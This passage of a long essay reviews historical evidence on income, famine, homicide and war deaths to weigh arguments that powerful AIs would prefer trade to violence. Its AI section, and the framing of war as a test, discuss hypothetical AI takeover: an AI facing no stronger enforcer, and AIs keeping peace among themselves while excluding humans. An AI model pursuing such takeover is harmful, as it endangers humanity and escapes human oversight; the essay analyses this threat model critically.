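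These explanations can be combined, but some support the optimists' case better than others. North and Weingast's account fits the claim that secure property and law make people rich, and Mokyr's emphasizes the voluntary exchange of ideas. In Allen's account, coal matters more than cooperation, and in Pomeranz's, conquest played a real part in the escape.

### Income and poverty

The income figures come from the Maddison Project, which estimates past output for 169 countries. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and dividing it by the population gives income per person. The project reports these figures in "international dollars", which adjust for inflation and differences in the cost of living so that places and times can be compared.

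No country had official statistics that fully covered its output before 1900, and none in sub-Saharan Africa did before 1950. Economic historians usually have to estimate earlier output indirectly, from wages and the share of people living in towns. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) reproduces the Maddison Project's warning about this and lists as exceptions England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514, which collected enough information, mostly for tax, for a proper estimate. The project's database now has close to 2,800 observations from before 1820, compared with 158 in Maddison's original.

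Small differences in method can produce implausible estimates of past incomes. When researchers used China's official growth rates since the 1950s to work backwards from a recent estimate of its income, they got incomes well below subsistence for 1890 to the early 1950s. Hundreds of millions of people survived those years, so the growth rates were presumably too high, and the project now uses lower ones. In *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates*, Francis (2022) finds that estimates of the relative incomes of Britain and the United States between 1770 and 1950 also disagree widely, and he takes this as a sign of how little anyone knows about past income levels. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024) compares three ways of anchoring old incomes to modern prices and adjusts one of them with evidence from the others.

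The series that begins in AD 1 is even less reliable. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) joins three datasets, using World Bank figures from 1990 onward and projecting them backwards with growth rates from the other two. It rounds the earlier results because they are so uncertain. For many countries before 1500, Maddison took his population figures from McEvedy and Jones, who had often inferred them from their own impressions of the local economy. The almost flat line before 1800 therefore rests partly on evidence and partly on assumption. The rise since 1820 is too large for such problems to matter much.

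Average income can rise because a few people become much richer, so poverty has to be measured separately. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line to $3.00 a day at 2021 prices. By that standard, about 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, or more than two in five people worldwide. In 2025 the number was a little over 800 million, or about one in ten.

The economic historian Michail Moatsos has made estimates that go back further, to 1820, of how many people could afford a minimal basket of food, fuel and housing. About three-quarters of the world's people could not afford it in 1820, compared with about a tenth in 2018. The number who could not afford it was nearly 800 million in both years, while the number who could rose from about 250 million to nearly seven billion.

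### Hunger and famine

Undernourishment and famine are different and have different histories. Someone is undernourished if they regularly eat too little for a normal, active life. Most undernourished people do not starve to death, though hunger stunts children and makes disease more dangerous. A famine is a sudden collapse in access to food that kills many people in one place, through starvation and the infections that accompany it.

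The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has estimated undernourishment since 1975, as Carbon Brief's *UN report* (2025) explains. FAO's latest report, *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), estimates that 645 million people were hungry in 2025. That was 7.8 percent of humanity, down from 8.1 percent in 2024 and 8.6 percent in 2022. At the report's launch press conference, the United Nations gave a range of 608 to 696 million. The estimated fall of 14 million since 2024 is much smaller than the width of that range, so the change in a single year means little. The decline since 2022 also follows a sharp rise in hunger in 2020 and 2021.

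A broader measure, "moderate or severe food insecurity", includes people who cannot count on getting enough decent food, even if they are not undernourished. By this measure, 25.8 percent of the world's population was food insecure in 2025, down from 28.7 percent in 2020, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2026). In Africa the figure was 56.6 percent. UN News (2026) reports that Africa also had some 309 million undernourished people, nearly half the world total and, for the first time, more than any other region.

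Deaths from famine have fallen much further. Joe Hasell and Max Roser of Our World in Data compiled estimates of famine deaths, which total about 128 million from the 1860s to 2016. In the 1870s, when drought struck India and northern China, famine killed roughly 140 of every 100,000 people in the world each year. The rate was around 80 in the 1920s and 1940s, and around 50 in the 1960s, mostly because of China's Great Leap Forward. In the early 2010s it was below 1.

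The World Peace Foundation, a research institute at Tufts University, keeps a list of episodes of mass starvation that killed at least 100,000 people. In *Mass Starvation* (2017), Alex de Waal, then its director, calculates that these episodes killed an average of 928,000 people a year between 1870 and 1980 and about 75,000 a year afterwards. Nobody counted most of these deaths at the time, and estimates for the Great Leap Forward alone range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. But the decline is far larger than the differences between estimates, and it happened while the population multiplied, contrary to what one would expect from Malthus.

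More food explains only part of the decline in starvation. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people can starve where food is available. In 1943, when famine killed between two and three million people in Bengal, the food supply was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years and higher than in 1941, when there had been no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and rural labourers' wages had not kept up. Sen later argued that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because a government that faces elections and a free press has a strong incentive to prevent one.

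The historian Cormac Ó Gráda thinks that Bengal's shortage was worse than Sen allowed, but he still blames the authorities for failing to make up for it. De Waal goes further than either, preferring to speak of one group starving another, because governments and armies have caused most of the great modern famines through requisitions, blockades and sieges, or by blocking relief.

Recent famines fit de Waal's account. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, governments and charities, generally declares a famine only when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, about 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day of hunger or related disease. In August 2024 it confirmed famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's North Darfur, and later in other parts of Sudan,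 including the besieged city of El Fasher. In August 2025 it confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate, during the war between Israel and Hamas. That December, after a ceasefire, it found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

Sudan remained in danger throughout 2026. In May, nearly 19.5 million people there, two in every five, faced crisis levels of hunger, according to the World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026). A drought linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, then affected roughly half the country, according to an October alert carried by allAfrica (2026). The International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* reported that child malnutrition in two South Darfur camps was by then above the famine threshold. In September, the IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) warned that flooding had brought a new risk of famine to Somalia as well.

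The weather matters, but it does the most damage where war has already depleted food supplies. In June, *UN warns of acute hunger as famine risks rise* (Morning Star, 2026) reported that UN agencies expected hunger to worsen in 13 places. By late November the number had risen to 16, according to *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026). The agencies considered Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen the worst, and named conflict among the main causes.

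This complicates using falling starvation as evidence that people gain by cooperating. If Sen and de Waal are right, famine declined largely because fewer rulers inflicted it or ignored it. That is good evidence that people can restrain the powerful, but weaker evidence that the powerful restrain themselves because it is unprofitable to starve people, since an army that besieges a city often expects to gain from it.

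### Believing that wealth is fixed

People who live in a Malthusian economy have reason to think of wealth as a fixed stock. The anthropologist George Foster described this outlook in *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good* (1965), drawing on his work in Tzintzuntzan, a village in western Mexico. He argued that villagers behaved as if the supply of all good things, including land, health, friendship and honour, was fixed. On this view, a neighbour who did unusually well must have done so at somebody else's expense. Foster thought this was quite realistic about land and wealth in such a village, where fields were limited and working them harder produced little more.

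Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva studied similar beliefs in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2023). They asked about 20,000 Americans whether gains for one group come at the expense of another, with questions about ethnic groups, social classes, immigrants and trade between countries. People who saw one of these relationships as zero-sum tended to see the others that way too. They were also more likely to support redistribution, affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration, so the belief is associated with both left-wing and right-wing policies.

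Americans whose parents and grandparents had moved up in the world were less inclined to zero-sum thinking, as were those with immigrant ancestors. Descendants of enslaved people were more inclined to it, which is unsurprising, since other people had become rich at their ancestors' expense.

In the World Values Survey, people in dozens of countries place themselves on a scale between the view that people can only get rich at the expense of others and the view that wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone. Chinoy and colleagues also found that respondents who had grown up during slower economic growth leaned more towards the first view. This may help explain why young Americans think in more zero-sum terms than older ones, who grew up in the boom after the Second World War. The evidence is a correlation, and slow growth may come with other troubles that make people suspicious. But it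 fits Foster's idea that people generalise from the economy they know, as optimists in rich countries may also be doing.

### Who shared in the growth

Average income can rise while some people lose everything. The Maddison Project's estimates of American incomes in the eighteenth century cover the settler colonies but leave out the indigenous population, which had collapsed after Europeans arrived. These series also exclude animals, such as the horses that pulled ploughs. Among the people counted, the gains have been very uneven. Our World in Data puts average income below $1,000 a year in the poorest countries and at more than 50 times as much in rich ones.

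Plunder moves goods from one owner to another, so it doesn't increase the world total. People must have produced almost all of the hundredfold increase in world output since 1820. But that output includes forced labor. Some people worked because an owner would have whipped them if they had refused, and a bale of cotton picked by slaves added as much to the total as any other bale.

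## The fall in homicide and its causes

Optimists also cite the decline of murder. The usual measure is the homicide rate, which counts unlawful intentional killings per 100,000 people per year and leaves out deaths in war. Sweden has national figures from the mid-eighteenth century, but most of Europe has them only from the nineteenth. For earlier periods, historians have to combine court records with estimates of the local population.

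### From court rolls to a curve

In 1278 a panel of royal justices, called an eyre, came to London to inquire into every homicide since the last such visit, 25 years earlier. The clerks listed 145, two of which followed a game of chess. In another case, Symonet Spinelli quarrelled with Geoffrey Bereman, left, returned later that day with a servant and killed Bereman in a second quarrel.

*Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) uses this list to show how to estimate a homicide rate. The 145 killings in 25 years average 5.8 a year. If 40,000 people lived in London, the rate was 14.5 per 100,000. But nobody took a census of London in 1278, and if 80,000 people lived there, the rate was only about 7.

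The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr drew the first long-run curve of homicide rates in 1981. He plotted about thirty estimates for English towns and counties between 1200 and 1800, added modern figures for London, and fitted a line through them. The line fell from about 20 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the Middle Ages to 10 around 1600 and about 1 in the twentieth century.

Eisner, a criminologist at Cambridge, then collected about 390 estimates for five parts of Europe from more than ninety publications. By 2014 his database had 823 estimates. The table gives his 2003 averages for selected periods. Brackets mark averages based on fewer than five estimates.

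| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | (56) |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | (73) |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | (7) | (12) |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 18 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
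| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Eisner estimates that homicide rates fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. The fall seems to have begun in England and the Low Countries. Swedish rates dropped steeply after about 1620, while southern Italy and Sardinia still had rates well above 20 per 100,000 in the late eighteenth century. By the 1960s, the differences within western Europe had almost disappeared.

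In any one century, the highest estimates behind these averages are typically about ten times the lowest. Some of the changes in the averages are probably not real. For example, the German and Swiss average falls by more than half between the first two rows, which Eisner attributes to a change of source, from lists of banished suspects to records of trials.

Western Europe's homicide rates reached their lowest known level, about 0.4 to 0.6, around 1950. They then rose until the early 1990s, even though doctors were saving more of the wounded. Recorded assaults and robberies rose much faster. Professional Security, a trade magazine, reported that a 2023 study by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) had found a modest decline in homicide in Europe over the previous decade.

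### The dispute over the early figures

Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues, a group of German historians to whom Eisner gave access to his database, argue in *Hard numbers?* (2021) that nobody has yet proved a long-term decline in homicide since the Middle Ages.

One criticism of the historical homicide estimates is that their sources count different things. Coroners listed victims, courts listed defendants, and some German towns listed people they had banished. Legal definitions also changed. Until 1734, Swedish law counted some fatal accidents as manslaughter, and a narrower definition accounts for part of the later fall in recorded homicide in Stockholm.

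The English record also has a gap from about 1350 to 1559, a period from which almost nothing survives that historians could use to calculate a homicide rate. The English decline may have begun during this gap, and the records before and after it come from different kinds of court.

The population figures may be less reliable than the counts of killings. One widely used study of thirteenth-century England estimated the population by taking the number of heads of household in the Domesday Book, a survey from the 1080s, and multiplying it by 5 for families and servants, then by 2.5 for growth. For the late sixteenth century, Eisner's database used an estimate of at most 12,000 people in Hertfordshire, where later research found about 58,000. With the better population figures, Hertfordshire's homicide rate in the early seventeenth century drops from 17.4 to 3.6, and Sussex's from 8.9 to 2.4.

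Small towns can have extreme homicide rates even when few people are killed. In the mid-seventeenth century, the Swedish town of Vadstena had a rate of 120 per 100,000 people a year, but only about 400 people lived there, so this meant about one killing every two years.

Schwerhoff and colleagues also found that researchers tend to trust high medieval figures and explain away low ones. A well-known rate of 110 for Oxford in the 1340s comes from a town of about 6,000 people. The historian who calculated it had six years of records but used only four, dropping the first and last years because they contained so few killings that he thought them incomplete. For Nuremberg, another historian left out every year without a recorded homicide and got rates between 20 and 65. When Schwerhoff and colleagues put back the years in which clerks had recorded other crimes, the average over eight decades was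 7.5.

Eisner had already answered earlier doubts of this kind. He argues that an error of 50 or 60 percent in a population figure hardly matters when he is trying to detect a tenfold or even fiftyfold change. With hundreds of estimates from different places and types of record, he thinks the overall pattern "cannot plausibly be interpreted as a result of systematic distortion". He also points out that some errors hide part of the decline. In early modern Amsterdam, perhaps as few as one homicide in ten led to a suspect in court. As the authorities caught more killers, court records would have shown homicide rising even if the actual rate had stayed the same.

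Medicine has the opposite effect, since many medieval victims would survive today. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day after the attack, and modern hospitals could probably save most people who survive that long. But medicine did little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, so it can't explain the earlier fall in homicide.

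Random errors may cancel out over hundreds of estimates, but the bias from habitually choosing the highest medieval figures would not, so the Oxford and Nuremberg cases weaken Eisner's reply. The population errors are less damaging than they look. Correcting Hertfordshire and Sussex lowers the homicide rates around 1600, which makes the fall after that date smaller but the fall before it larger. Recent estimates of England's medieval population also tend to be lower than the old ones, which would raise the medieval rates.

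A rough test of the decline is to lower the medieval homicide rate deliberately. Eisner's average for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries is 32 homicides per 100,000 people a year. If we halve it because the populations might have been twice as large as estimated, and halve it again to exclude victims whom modern doctors would have saved, the rate is 8. That is still nearly six times the twentieth-century average of 1.4, though most of the medieval figures come from towns and the modern ones cover whole countries.

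The evidence after 1600 is much better. Kent has an unbroken series from 1560 to 1985, in which the homicide rate falls from between 3 and 6 to between 0.3 and 0.7. Even Schwerhoff and his colleagues accept that violence seems to have declined in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in parts of England, in Frankfurt, in Stockholm and to some extent in Amsterdam. But not every place saw a large decline. Cologne's register of violent deaths gives a rate of 10.7 for 1468–1481 and 8 for 1699–1718.

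### Murder in the world today

Nobody has a comparable series for the world as a whole. The UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* gives a global homicide rate of 5.9 in 2015 and 5.1 in 2024. According to a UN passage that Human Progress quotes, the rate had stayed at about 6 for the ten years before 2015. The recent worldwide fall is therefore small, and the dramatic decline happened in Europe.

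Homicide rates vary widely by region. In 2024 the rate per 100,000 people was 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 11.7 in sub-Saharan Africa, 2.8 in Central and Southern Asia and 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. If Eisner's figure of 15 for thirteenth-century London is about right, the average person in Latin America and the Caribbean was more likely to die by homicide than a Londoner was then, even though modern hospitals save some victims who would have died in the thirteenth century.

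Homicide in Latin America fell again in 2025. InSight Crime, which studies organised crime in the region, counted at least 108,838 murders there and a median rate of about 17.6 per 100,000 people, more than 5 percent below the year before. Homicide still reached new highs in Ecuador and Haiti. Global Issues' *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (2023) reported that Africa had the most homicides of any continent in 2021, about 176,000, and that its rate showed no sign of falling.

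Even modern homicide figures involve some guessing. UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* explains that if a country has reported only one rate since 2000, UNODC assumes the same rate for every year. If a country has reported none, UNODC normally uses the regional average, though it sorts African countries into three groups by how insecure they are. The global rate is probably about right, but the trends for countries that rarely report are weak evidence of real change.

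### Evidence from skeletons

For periods before courts kept records, the only direct evidence of violence comes from bones. In *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023) examined data on 3,539 skeletons from seven countries. They measured violence by the share of people with head injuries or wounds from weapons.

The evidence shows no steady decline in injuries. They were fairly rare among early farmers, who lived far apart and could avoid each other. They were most common between about 4500 and 3300 BC, when the first cities were growing and elites competed to control them. They became rarer over the next 1,800 years, as city-states developed into kingdoms with courts and written laws. They became more common again between 1500 and 400 BC, a period of drought, collapsing states and conquering empires, though the evidence for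 the first few centuries of that period is thin.

In 2026, Manuel Eisner and a co-author, Peng, reviewed studies of this kind from several continents. *Broken Skulls and the State!*, an essay on their findings, reports that roughly 10 to 25 percent of adults in prehistoric samples had head injuries. Many of these injuries had healed, and some were accidental. *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so*, a commentary on the same review, reports that only about 1 to 3 percent of people in ordinary burials had head injuries from around the time of death. Steven Pinker had put violent deaths among hunter-gatherers at 15 to 25 percent.

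Those percentages are shares of all deaths, so they cannot be compared directly with homicide rates. If people lived for 30 years on average, about 3,300 of every 100,000 died each year. Fatal violence in 1 to 3 percent of deaths then means about 33 to 100 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, and Pinker's range means 500 to 830. The lower estimate is still at or above Eisner's average for medieval Europe. It also leaves out people who died of an arrow in the stomach or whose bodies were left on a battlefield.

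Pinker's sources have another weakness. *How violent was the pre agricultural world* (2023), a report on the website for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, points out that most studies of small-scale societies concern people who live mainly by farming. Those studies may tell us little about the time before farming, which makes up about 96 percent of human history.

Researchers can't use skeletons to separate murder from war. Popular Science's *Why societies experience cycles of violence and peace* observes that a wound does not reveal the killer's motive, and that some victims died as sacrifices. Baten and his colleagues included burials connected with battles, which had significantly more injuries than others. A fall in their measure could mean fewer murders, fewer battles, or that professional soldiers did the fighting instead of the general population.

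### Force, trade and manners

In the 1930s, before anyone had plotted the figures, the German sociologist Norbert Elias worked out the best-known explanation for Europe's decline in homicide. In *The Civilizing Process* he argued that medieval knights lived by fighting until kings gradually took away their right to use force. At court, a nobleman got ahead by planning and good manners. Trade expanded inside the pacified kingdoms, and people came to depend on others they would never meet. Men who could keep their tempers did better in this world. Restraint became a habit that parents taught their children and other classes copied.

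Elias combined three causes that later writers often treat as competing explanations: a state with a monopoly on force, mutual dependence through trade, and greater self-control. These causes tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. In the Bronze Age Middle East, written law expanded most between 2400 and 1700 BC, and long-distance trade peaked at about the same time. Baten and colleagues found that drought, population and new military technology did not explain the fall in injuries, and that inequality rose while injuries fell. But they draw no causal conclusion about states or trade.

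Some comparisons help isolate the effect of enforcement. *Broken Skulls and the State!* recounts estimates by Eisner and colleagues of 20 to 30 homicides per 100,000 people in fourteenth-century London and York, but 90 to 100 in Oxford. About three-quarters of the known victims and killers in Oxford were clerics, mostly students. The ordinary courts could not try them, and church courts usually let them off with a penance or a fine. Arrest rates were highest in London and lowest in Oxford. However, Oxford was also full of armed young men far from home, and Schwerhoff and his colleagues distrust its records in particular.

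The American West is a cleaner test, because gold and silver strikes drew settlers to places before any government was ready to govern them. In *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026) collected records of violence between settlers and more than 200 tribes. Small groups of settlers in counties with almost no working government drove most of the conflicts. The killings stopped when state institutions were established, though by then the settlers held much of the land.

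Even so, a strong state is not enough to end violence. Italian cities had one policeman for every 145 to 800 inhabitants and well-developed bureaucracies, yet they stayed violent for centuries. England had few officials and hardly any troops, and the Low Countries were a loose association of largely independent provinces, but both became peaceful early. Public executions do not seem to have helped much anywhere. In early eighteenth-century Stockholm, they encouraged murder. Some suicidal women feared that killing themselves would send them to hell, so they killed someone else, usually their own child, in order to repent and be executed. Women made up 45 percent of the city's killers.

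Eisner suspects that the fall in homicide depended on whether people trusted the state enough to take their quarrels to it. Where Italians saw the authorities as an enemy, families went on settling scores themselves. Colonial New England also fits this explanation. Its homicide rate was over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637, between 7 and 9 for the next four decades, and about 1 at the end of the eighteenth century. The historian Randolph Roth found that the sudden drop came as the colonists developed intense feelings of Protestant and racial solidarity, in wars against the native population and the French and in a revolt against their Catholic king. It did not coincide with stronger courts and better policing.

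People have long argued that trade reduces violence. Adam Smith believed that commerce had gradually brought order and security to people who used to live in constant war with their neighbours. In the late nineteenth century, Europe's commercial regions were the safest. The district of Milan had a homicide rate of 3.6 in the early 1880s, compared with 45.1 in the district of Palermo. But Milan also had better schools and different relations with the state, so trade may not explain the gap. Homicide has also risen while trade flourished. It rose in the first half of the nineteenth century in the industrial centres of northern England, Wales and Scotland, which were among the world's busiest places for manufacturing and trade. It rose again across western Europe after 1950, while trade grew exceptionally fast.

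Criminal markets show what trade is like when nobody enforces agreements. Drug gangs make money through voluntary exchange, but they can't sue a supplier who cheats them or a rival who moves into their territory. According to Global Issues, organised crime accounted for half of all homicides in the Americas in 2021, and competition between gangs can make the homicide rate jump. Trafficking doesn't always lead to violence, though. El Salvador INFO's *A 10-Year Look at Latin America’s Changing Homicide Rates* attributes the recent rise in Caribbean homicides more to local gangs and petty robbery than to cocaine networks. In El Salvador, the homicide rate has fallen by 98 percent since 2015, when it was 107 per 100,000 people. The government has jailed tens of thousands of suspected gang members since 2022, but much of the fall came before that.

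Trade also does not easily explain which killings disappeared. Most medieval homicides grew out of quarrels between men rather than robberies. The men were often drunk, and the quarrel was often over an insult. In sixteenth-century Arras, 45 percent of recorded homicides took place in or just outside a tavern. Between the late Middle Ages and the eighteenth century, the overall rate in Eisner's data on victims fell from about 30 to about 3, while the share of victims who were women rose from 7 to 27 percent. The rate therefore fell about thirteenfold for men and less than threefold for women. Men largely stopped fighting to the death in public, and it is not obvious that they stopped because they had found a more profitable way to get what they wanted.

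Self-control and changing ideas of honour fit this pattern better. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had insulted his family. The judges called it honourable manslaughter, fined him, and let him return to respectable life. By the end of the sixteenth century, courts across Europe were treating such killings as crimes. From about the middle of the seventeenth, people in northern Europe were less alarmed by insults. Jarrick and Söderberg, who studied Swedish towns after 1630, found no growth in state intervention to match the fall in violence. They connect the decline with the Lutheran church's teaching on sin and with growing sympathy for the weak.

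Such explanations can easily become circular. If the only evidence that people had more self-control is that they killed less often, self-control can't explain why they killed less. Concern for honour may also have depended on how well the law was enforced. A man whom no court will protect has good reason to show that he is dangerous to cross, and less reason once he can turn to a judge. Courts that people trusted seem to have mattered more than either fear of the state or the profits of trade, but most of the evidence is only that these things changed at around the same time.

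### What the cause implies for an AI

Each of these causes would affect a powerful AI differently. Punishment makes an attack less attractive. Trade gives an agent a reason to stay peaceful, as long as the other side has something to sell. Self-control and a sense of right and wrong may stop an agent from considering an attack at all.

If enforcement by a stronger power caused most of the fall in homicide, then the fall shows that people mostly refrain from killing when somebody stronger will catch them, or when they trust somebody stronger to protect them. It doesn't show that agents keep the peace because they benefit from it, and an AI capable of a violent takeover would face nobody stronger.

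This weakens some versions of the optimistic argument more than others. Robin Hanson expects robots to live under the same law as people and to gain power gradually. The history of homicide supports him if the law still has enough force, perhaps from other AIs, to punish any one AI. Matthew Barnett makes the stronger claim that even an AI that could win a violent conflict would usually prefer to trade. Murder statistics give this claim little support, because few murderers could have defeated everyone who would have tried to punish them.

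Europe's upper classes are the closest example in this record of powerful agents giving up violence. In fourteenth-century Venice, nobles were about 4 percent of the population but 18 percent of prosecuted violent offenders, and they often attacked people of lower rank. In the late eighteenth century, nobles in Sardinia were still killing at the same rate as everyone else, about 37 per 100,000, but the rich further north had largely stopped. Elias would credit the kings who subdued them. But in Amsterdam, which had no king, wealthy churchgoers seem to have renounced violence after 1620, while poorer men kept fighting with knives. In the Auvergne, in central France, nobles withdrew from violence in the eighteenth century as they came to value merit more than military honour. These cases are more encouraging for optimists, but they also suggest that the values of the powerful mattered, a factor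 that Hanson's argument for law over values plays down.

Peace within a group is also weak evidence of how its members will treat outsiders. Mesopotamian kings reduced violence at home while fighting wars along their eastern borders. New England's colonists became less likely to murder one another partly because they had united against the Native Americans whose land they were taking. AIs with their own courts and reasons to trust each other could keep a similar peace among themselves without extending it to humans.

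## Whether deaths in war have declined

War is a better test than murder of how powerful agents treat one another, because a government that invades its neighbour, like an AI capable of a violent takeover, has no court or police force above it. Only the victim, its allies and the invader's own judgement can hold the invader back. If states fight less than they used to, that supports the optimists' case in a way that the fall in homicide can't.

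### The Long Peace

The historian John Gaddis coined the term "Long Peace" for the decades after 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union armed themselves heavily but never fought each other directly. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, Pinker uses the term slightly more broadly to mean that wars between great powers, and between developed countries, have fallen essentially to zero. He presents this as a fact about the past, not a forecast. He also doesn't claim that the improvement was steady, since he says great-power wars became increasingly destructive from 1500 to 1945.

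Pinker doubts that the change was luck. When he wrote, wars of conquest had almost vanished, conscription and military spending as a share of output had fallen, and developed states no longer planned for war with one another. Scholars had noticed many of these changes about thirty years earlier and the peace continued, so they had not simply picked out a lucky run in hindsight. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since weakened the point about conquest.

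He also prefers to count deaths as a share of the population. This choice matters a great deal, as shown by some estimates that Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. The last two columns are calculated from their figures for deaths, dates and world population.

| War | Deaths | Share of world population | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
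| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 18.8% | 0.31% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 5.4% | 0.68% |
| First World War | 15 million | 0.9% | 0.22% |
| Second World War | 73 million | 3.2% | 0.53% |

The Second World War killed the most people, but the Three Kingdoms wars killed six times as large a share of humanity. Because those wars lasted ten times as long, the Second World War killed a larger share per year. The Chinese figures are very uncertain. Historians long inferred the toll of the An Lushan rebellion from a drop in the tax census, but the drop may only mean that fewer officials were left to count people. The true toll could be a tenth of their estimate.

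Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, defend counting war deaths per head because it approximates the risk to a random person, which is also why criminologists use homicide rates. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that counting per head assumes each extra person adds equally to the violence, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The world's population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline.

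Neither count is ideal for the argument about AI, because deaths depend on weapons and medicine as well as on willingness to attack. The number of wars that groups start measures that willingness more directly.

### Heavy tails

Suppose that in any decade there is a 90 percent chance that wars kill 100,000 people and a 10 percent chance that they kill 10 million. The long-run average is 1.09 million deaths a decade. But there is a 48 percent chance of seven decades in a row with the lower toll, and anyone who estimated the average from those decades alone would get 100,000, about one-eleventh of the true figure. This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large events account for much of the total.

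The median war between states since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million, not counting civilians. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker meteorologist, proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x* raised to a negative power. Clauset illustrates power laws by imagining that Americans' heights followed one, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. He confirmed that wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths follow a power law and estimated the power at −1.53, which means that about 30 percent of the wars above any given size in this range would also exceed ten times that size.

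In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008 to study why some wars become much deadlier than others. They found that a war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as to become ten times less deadly. Because each change multiplies the previous year's deaths, a few wars grow enormous. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further.

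### The case that it was luck

Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The best-fitting curve had such a heavy tail that the average war would kill infinitely many people. That is impossible, so they capped the size of a war at the world's population and used the curve to estimate a "shadow mean", an average that allows for wars deadlier than any so far. For wars that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. To allow for gaps in the record, they repeated the analysis 100,000 times, leaving out up to a tenth of the larger wars. The tail was still extremely heavy in more than 99 percent of the runs.

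In Cirillo and Taleb's data, wars with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average. If such wars arrive at random, a gap of sixty years or more is slightly more likely than not. Scaling the death tolls of old wars to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years and cuts the chance of a gap of sixty years or more to about 18 percent, which is still too high to rule out luck. However, Cirillo and Taleb have not published their data, and they combine conflicts of every kind, whereas Pinker's Long Peace concerns only great powers and developed countries.

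Clauset used the Correlates of War project's public list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of the list. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated alternative histories by keeping the year in which each war began and drawing its size at random from the whole list. In 62 percent of them, some period of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars, so a peace this long is quite ordinary even if large wars have not become less likely.

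Whether luck could explain the small number of large wars after 1940 depends on how one frames the question. Clauset looked for a quiet stretch anywhere in 181 years, which favors luck as an explanation. Luck looks much less plausible if the test starts in 1940. If large wars had kept arriving at random at their pre-1940 rate, the chance of five or fewer in the next 64 years would have been only about 5 percent. But this test is biased against luck, because we pick 1940 only after seeing what followed, and the earlier rate includes both world wars.

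Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be distinguishable from chance by the usual standard. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter. At least one has occurred since then. Russia's war in Ukraine passed his threshold for a large war more than three times over in 2025 alone. If nothing has changed, his model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. He accepts that 95 wars are too few for a powerful test, so his result rules out a dramatic change but not a modest one.

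The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic. He asked whether states had become more peaceable or just had fewer opportunities to fight, according to National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike*. In *Only the Dead* (2021), he found that states started conflicts less often after the Cold War, but this drop followed nearly two centuries of steady increase. He found no long-term decline in the deadliness of war, and no fall in the chance that a small war becomes a huge one. According to the Mershon Center's *What’s preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that if the world has fifty wars a century, there is about a 13 percent chance that one of them will kill more than 1 percent of humanity in battle, or less than 0.3 percent per war.

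Braumoeller thought that international orders, such as the Western alliance, keep the peace among their members, but he found that they also make war between rival orders more likely.

### The case that something changed

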